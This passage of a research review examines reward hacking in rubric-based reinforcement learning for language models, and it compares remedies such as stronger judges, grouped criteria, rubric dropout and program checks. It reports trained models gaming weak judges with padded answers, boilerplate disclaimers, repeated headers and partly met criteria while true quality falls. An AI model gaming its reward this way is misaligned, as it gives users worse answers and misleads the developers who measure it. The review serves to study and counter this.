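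*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this incentive before any training by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how a weighted-sum reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

### Weak and strong judges in training

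*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the problem. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge model, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then independently graded the answers with the same rubrics. These three agreed with medical and science experts about as well as human graders usually agree with one another.

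With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising while the independent scores levelled off. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit was rejected by all three independent judges. With the weak judge, this share grew during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge just as much.

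In about a third of 53,447 cases where judges wrongly gave credit, the criterion had two requirements and the answer met only one. This matters for style rubrics because most of Chen and colleagues' ten presentation questions also combine several requirements. Anyone training on these questions should probably split them into single requirements first.

### Higher rubric scores, lower overall quality

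A stronger judge can't correct a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the medical model they had trained using the stronger judge. The three independent judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows the judges' average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

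| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The trained model's answers were nearly three times as long, which explains much of the table. The judges' instructions also favoured short answers to some extent. Judges had to give a separate mark for conciseness and rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness counted errors, so an answer three times as long would score lower even if the same share of its claims were wrong. The share of wrong claims in an answer had almost no correlation with how many of these rubric points it earned. The trained model may therefore have become more long-winded without becoming less accurate per claim, though that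 is still worse for a reader who wants a short answer.

Judgments without a rubric also depend heavily on the judge. In similar experiments, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two judge models compare science answers from the original and trained models. One judge preferred the original model in 1% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and the other in 90%. In medicine, both judges preferred the original, in 66% and 94% of such comparisons, so the medical result seems more reliable.

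### Facts, disclaimers and style

Mahmoud and colleagues blame the decline on what the rubrics reward. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts. Presence criteria, which give credit for something the answer contains, made up 90.2% of the weight. Absence criteria, which require the answer to be free of errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but not every way it could be misleading or bloated.

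During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The next table breaks these changes down by group. The last column shows how many points each group added to the total score, calculated as the group's weight times its improvement.

| Criteria | Share of weight | Met before | Met after | Points added |
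|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 70.6% | 24.1% | 38.5% | 10.2 |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 2.9 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 0.6 |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 0.1 |
| Constraints on content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | −0.3 |

The total score rose by about 13.5 points. Facts account for roughly 75% of the gain, disclaimers for 22% and style for only 5%. Disclaimers are the clearest example of easy points, since a sentence advising the user to see a doctor fits almost any medical answer. Style had less room to improve because the original model already met more than half of the style criteria. Longer answers also tended to meet more fact and disclaimer criteria, but length was much less closely associated with meeting style criteria.

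This study is therefore poor evidence that style items cause reward hacking. It does show that they didn't prevent it, since the model met slightly more of the style criteria while the judges' rating for conciseness fell by half. A rubric more focused on style could give a different result, and so could one about headings and lists, since a typical style item here required plain language. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, and they note that their analysis shows correlations rather than causes.

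### Grouping criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then tested it on HealthBench, a set of medical questions. They scored its answers with HealthBench's question-specific rubrics, which resemble the training rubrics, and with a separate set of physicians' criteria that they had not used in training. The physicians' criteria cover what the researchers call appropriateness, which is whether an answer makes the right decision for the user, such as whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

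| Reward used in training | Rubric score | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, changed weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

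Training on the weighted sum raised the rubric score and cut appropriateness by more than half. The trained model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with nearly 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case.

The proposed remedy groups related criteria, and an answer gets a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. In the example of the two medicines, the three content items would form a group worth 6. The plain answer would still score 0.60, but the formatted answer, which omits the warning, would drop to 0.40. The full method also rewrites each group as a short description that includes a condition for failing it, such as delaying urgent care.

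Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the full method recovered slightly more. A single overall score for the whole list did equally well, so the benefit seems to come from no longer rewarding each item separately, and may not depend on requiring answers to meet every criterion. Even the best result was far below the original model's 54.1, partly because an answer can still make up for a failed group with points from another.

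In one failed remedy, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave formatting and duplicate criteria no weight, but appropriateness did not improve. Formatting items were only 7.2% of the criteria, so removing them couldn't have changed much, but the result again suggests that they weren't the main cause.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set the whole reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion. Under this stricter rule, the formatted answer without the warning would get no reward. Their main comparison changes several things at once, so it can't show how much this rule helps.

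### Dropping criteria at random

A criterion that stays the same throughout training is easy to exploit, especially if it appears in thousands of rubrics. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "well-organized", which a model could satisfy everywhere by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary. To counter this, the method leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each update. It scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the comparison is fair.

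One study trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and checked their progress with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. For the largest model, dropping half the rubric criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine (to 30.1) and 7.0 in science (to 57.4). Dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none in medicine, the only subject where the study tried it.

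This study has the most direct evidence of a model exploiting structure. Without dropout, the model's answers late in training were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the length limit. Yang and colleagues say this text satisfied structural criteria while adding little content. They don't report how much of the reward came from those criteria, so the size of the effect is unknown.

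Dropping criteria slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peaks were similar, at 67.5 and 69.8. Stopping training at the peak would therefore have helped more than dropout did, but the training reward doesn't show when the peak has been reached.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find the point in training when the independent score is best, without an expensive judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then calculate how likely the model would be to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood peaked within 100 updates of the best independent score in all four of their main runs. With the weak judge, the training reward was still rising at or near the end of training.

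Dropout works less well when two criteria are nearly the same, because the model can still earn credit for the same behaviour if only one is dropped. For example, two of Chen and colleagues' questions require consistent terms. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues got better results when they dropped similar criteria together.

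### Checking by program

Yu and colleagues use a program for every criterion whose answer a program can check. A language model first extracts the relevant value, such as a number or a time, from the response, and the program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't given the correct value, so it can't copy it. A judge model handles the remaining criteria.

The researchers tested program checks on questions about images, using responses they had built to deserve no credit. The checks reduced undeserved credit from 15.1% to 11.5% when the responses never gave a final answer, and from 21.2% to 18.0% when the responses were deliberate attempts to fool the judge. Accuracy on ordinary responses was almost the same with or without the checks. The reductions are modest, but even a small loophole matters in training because the model can use it repeatedly.

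A program can check the mechanical criteria in style rubrics, such as valid Markdown, but using a program doesn't improve a poor criterion. If the program counts linking words, for example, a model could score well by starting every paragraph with "furthermore".

### Matching human text on twelve features

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to continue stories by established authors, and a judge model scored the results against a rubric. In a small additional experiment, they rewarded something closer to style by multiplying the rubric reward by a "surface factor", which a program calculates from how closely the text resembles the author's own continuation.

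The surface factor is the average of twelve feature scores: the number of paragraphs, the average and spread of sentence lengths, average word length, the share of long words, two measures of vocabulary variety, the rates of commas, semicolons, dashes, and question and exclamation marks, and the share of dialogue. Each feature scores 1 if it is within one standard deviation of the author's value. Beyond that, the score falls steadily to a minimum at four standard deviations. If the minimum were zero, a feature 2.5 standard deviations away would score 0.5, which would lower the surface factor by only about 0.04.

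| Feature | Authors | Original model | Rubric only | Rubric and surface factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average sentence length (words) | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Spread of sentence lengths | 12.58 | 6.44 | 14.83 | 12.23 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Question and exclamation marks per 100 words | 1.11 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
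| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubric alone raised the rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2 but also doubled the average sentence length, which the score did not reflect. Adding the surface factor brought several features close to the authors' values, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2.

Of the factors here, the spread of sentence lengths comes closest to measuring rhythm, but it ignores the order of the sentences. Four sentences of 5, 25, 5 and 25 words have the same average and spread as four of 5, 5, 25 and 25, although they sound different. A model could also reach the target spread by shortening sentences at random. Rhythm depends on where a short sentence falls and on its content, so this surface factor rewards a model for matching the sentence-length statistics of rhythmic prose, even if its own prose has no rhythm.

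Li, Jin and colleagues don't report a human comparison of the versions with and without the surface factor, so there is no evidence that readers noticed the change. The method would also be hard to apply to research reports, which rarely come with an expert's version of the same text to imitate. It seems more useful for detecting when training has distorted the prose. A developer would want to know, for example, that sentences averaged 27 words, against the authors' 17.

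### The case for style items in training

Developers have a good reason to train on style if readers want the features that rubrics score. The reading experiments suggest that readers often benefit from headings and from connecting words that show cause or contrast. A model that was never rewarded for structure might produce accurate reports that are hard to navigate.

Rubric training can also work well when the task is writing. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on the same weighted sum that made medical answers much worse raised appropriateness on writing tasks by 16 points. Two judge models that were given no rubric preferred the trained model's writing in at least 98% of the comparisons with a clear winner. The researchers don't know why the writing improved, and judge models may favor the same features, so a test with human readers would be more convincing.

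Rubrics can also penalize clutter. Li, Jin and colleagues had a language model repeatedly revise its instructions for writing rubrics until the rubrics scored expert human writing above model writing. The first rubrics for sections of scientific papers rewarded long lists of content. The revised rubrics gave most weight to leaving out material that belongs in another section, and 15% to 20% to conciseness. A fixed penalty for missing the target length kept the model from earning points by writing more.

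In a blind comparison on the researchers' own papers, judges preferred the trained model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2. For stories the result was 19 to 1. These results are encouraging, but the tests were very small and the judges were the researchers themselves. The method helped much less with Wikipedia articles, where the rubric score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0. Human writers scored 10.

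A model can also learn to exploit penalties. After the first round of training on paper sections, the model scored 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on, above the human score of 10. On a second set of rubrics, written to target its remaining faults, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0. Training on both sets brought its score on the second set back to 10.4, so developers who train on style will probably have to keep revising the rubric as the model's habits change.
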